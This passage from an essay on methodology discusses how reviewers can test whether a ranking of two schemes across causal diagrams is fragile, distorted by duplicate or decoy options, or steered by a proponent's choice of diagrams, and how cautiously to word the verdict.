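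Diagrams whose rankings match are harder to interpret. With only two schemes, a match is unavoidable because the rankings can differ on at most one pair. With six schemes there are 720 possible rankings, and two chosen at random would differ on at most one pair less than 1% of the time. Such a match is worth investigating, again by reading the diagrams and checking whether they share a central hypothesis.

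Duplicates also distort the fourth test. If P's proponent enters three versions of d1, there are seven diagrams and 127 subsets. P wins 64 of those subsets and Q wins 29. Merging the three versions restores the original result, in which P wins six of 31.

### Fragile verdicts and intent

A fragile verdict is weak evidence of steering, because honest comparisons are often close. If each of five diagrams were equally likely to favour P or Q, 62.5% of comparisons would split three to two. A reviewer who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that someone steered the comparison should raise that to only about 15% after seeing such a split, even if steered comparisons always end that way. Huang and colleagues similarly stress that a leaderboard can be fragile without adversarial intent.

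Rohrer and colleagues write that the multiverse "is not forensic". It shows what analysts could have done, but not what they did or why. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as dated drafts, messages or a record of earlier runs. For example, a draft might show that P's proponent calculated the Borda totals with and without D before proposing D.

Such evidence would not change the pairwise result, since Q beats P by three to two whatever anyone intended. D also affects the Borda count in the same way whether it was proposed honestly or as a decoy. Intent matters more for the judgments a reviewer can't recompute, such as which harms are worse and which arrows to leave out. If P's proponent added D to change the winner, the reviewer has good reason to ask someone else to redo the proponent's judgments.

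Even if the reviewer finds no sign of steering, the result is close, and the wording should reflect that. Oh recommends replacing "state-of-the-art" with narrower phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark". A panel could likewise write that Q ranks higher under three of the five diagrams, instead of calling Q the safer scheme.

A robust verdict can be misleading too. Suppose P's proponent drops d4 and d5 before anyone else sees them and adds d6 and d7. P now wins by four diagrams to one. No losing scheme affects the result, and making Q win would take four removals or four additions. P also wins in 26 of the 31 non-empty subsets of the diagrams, including all ten sets of three. The verdict looks strong because every test uses only the diagrams that the proponent chose.

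A reviewer can detect this only by looking outside the finished comparison. If the panel published its exclusions, the reviewer can restore d4 and d5, which reduces P's lead to four against three. If it didn't, the reviewer can follow Okubo's advice on choosing causal graphs and ask the person most likely to dispute the finding to draw a defensible graph under which it fails. Q's supporters could draw one under which P fails, and the reviewer could then check whether the panel had considered it.
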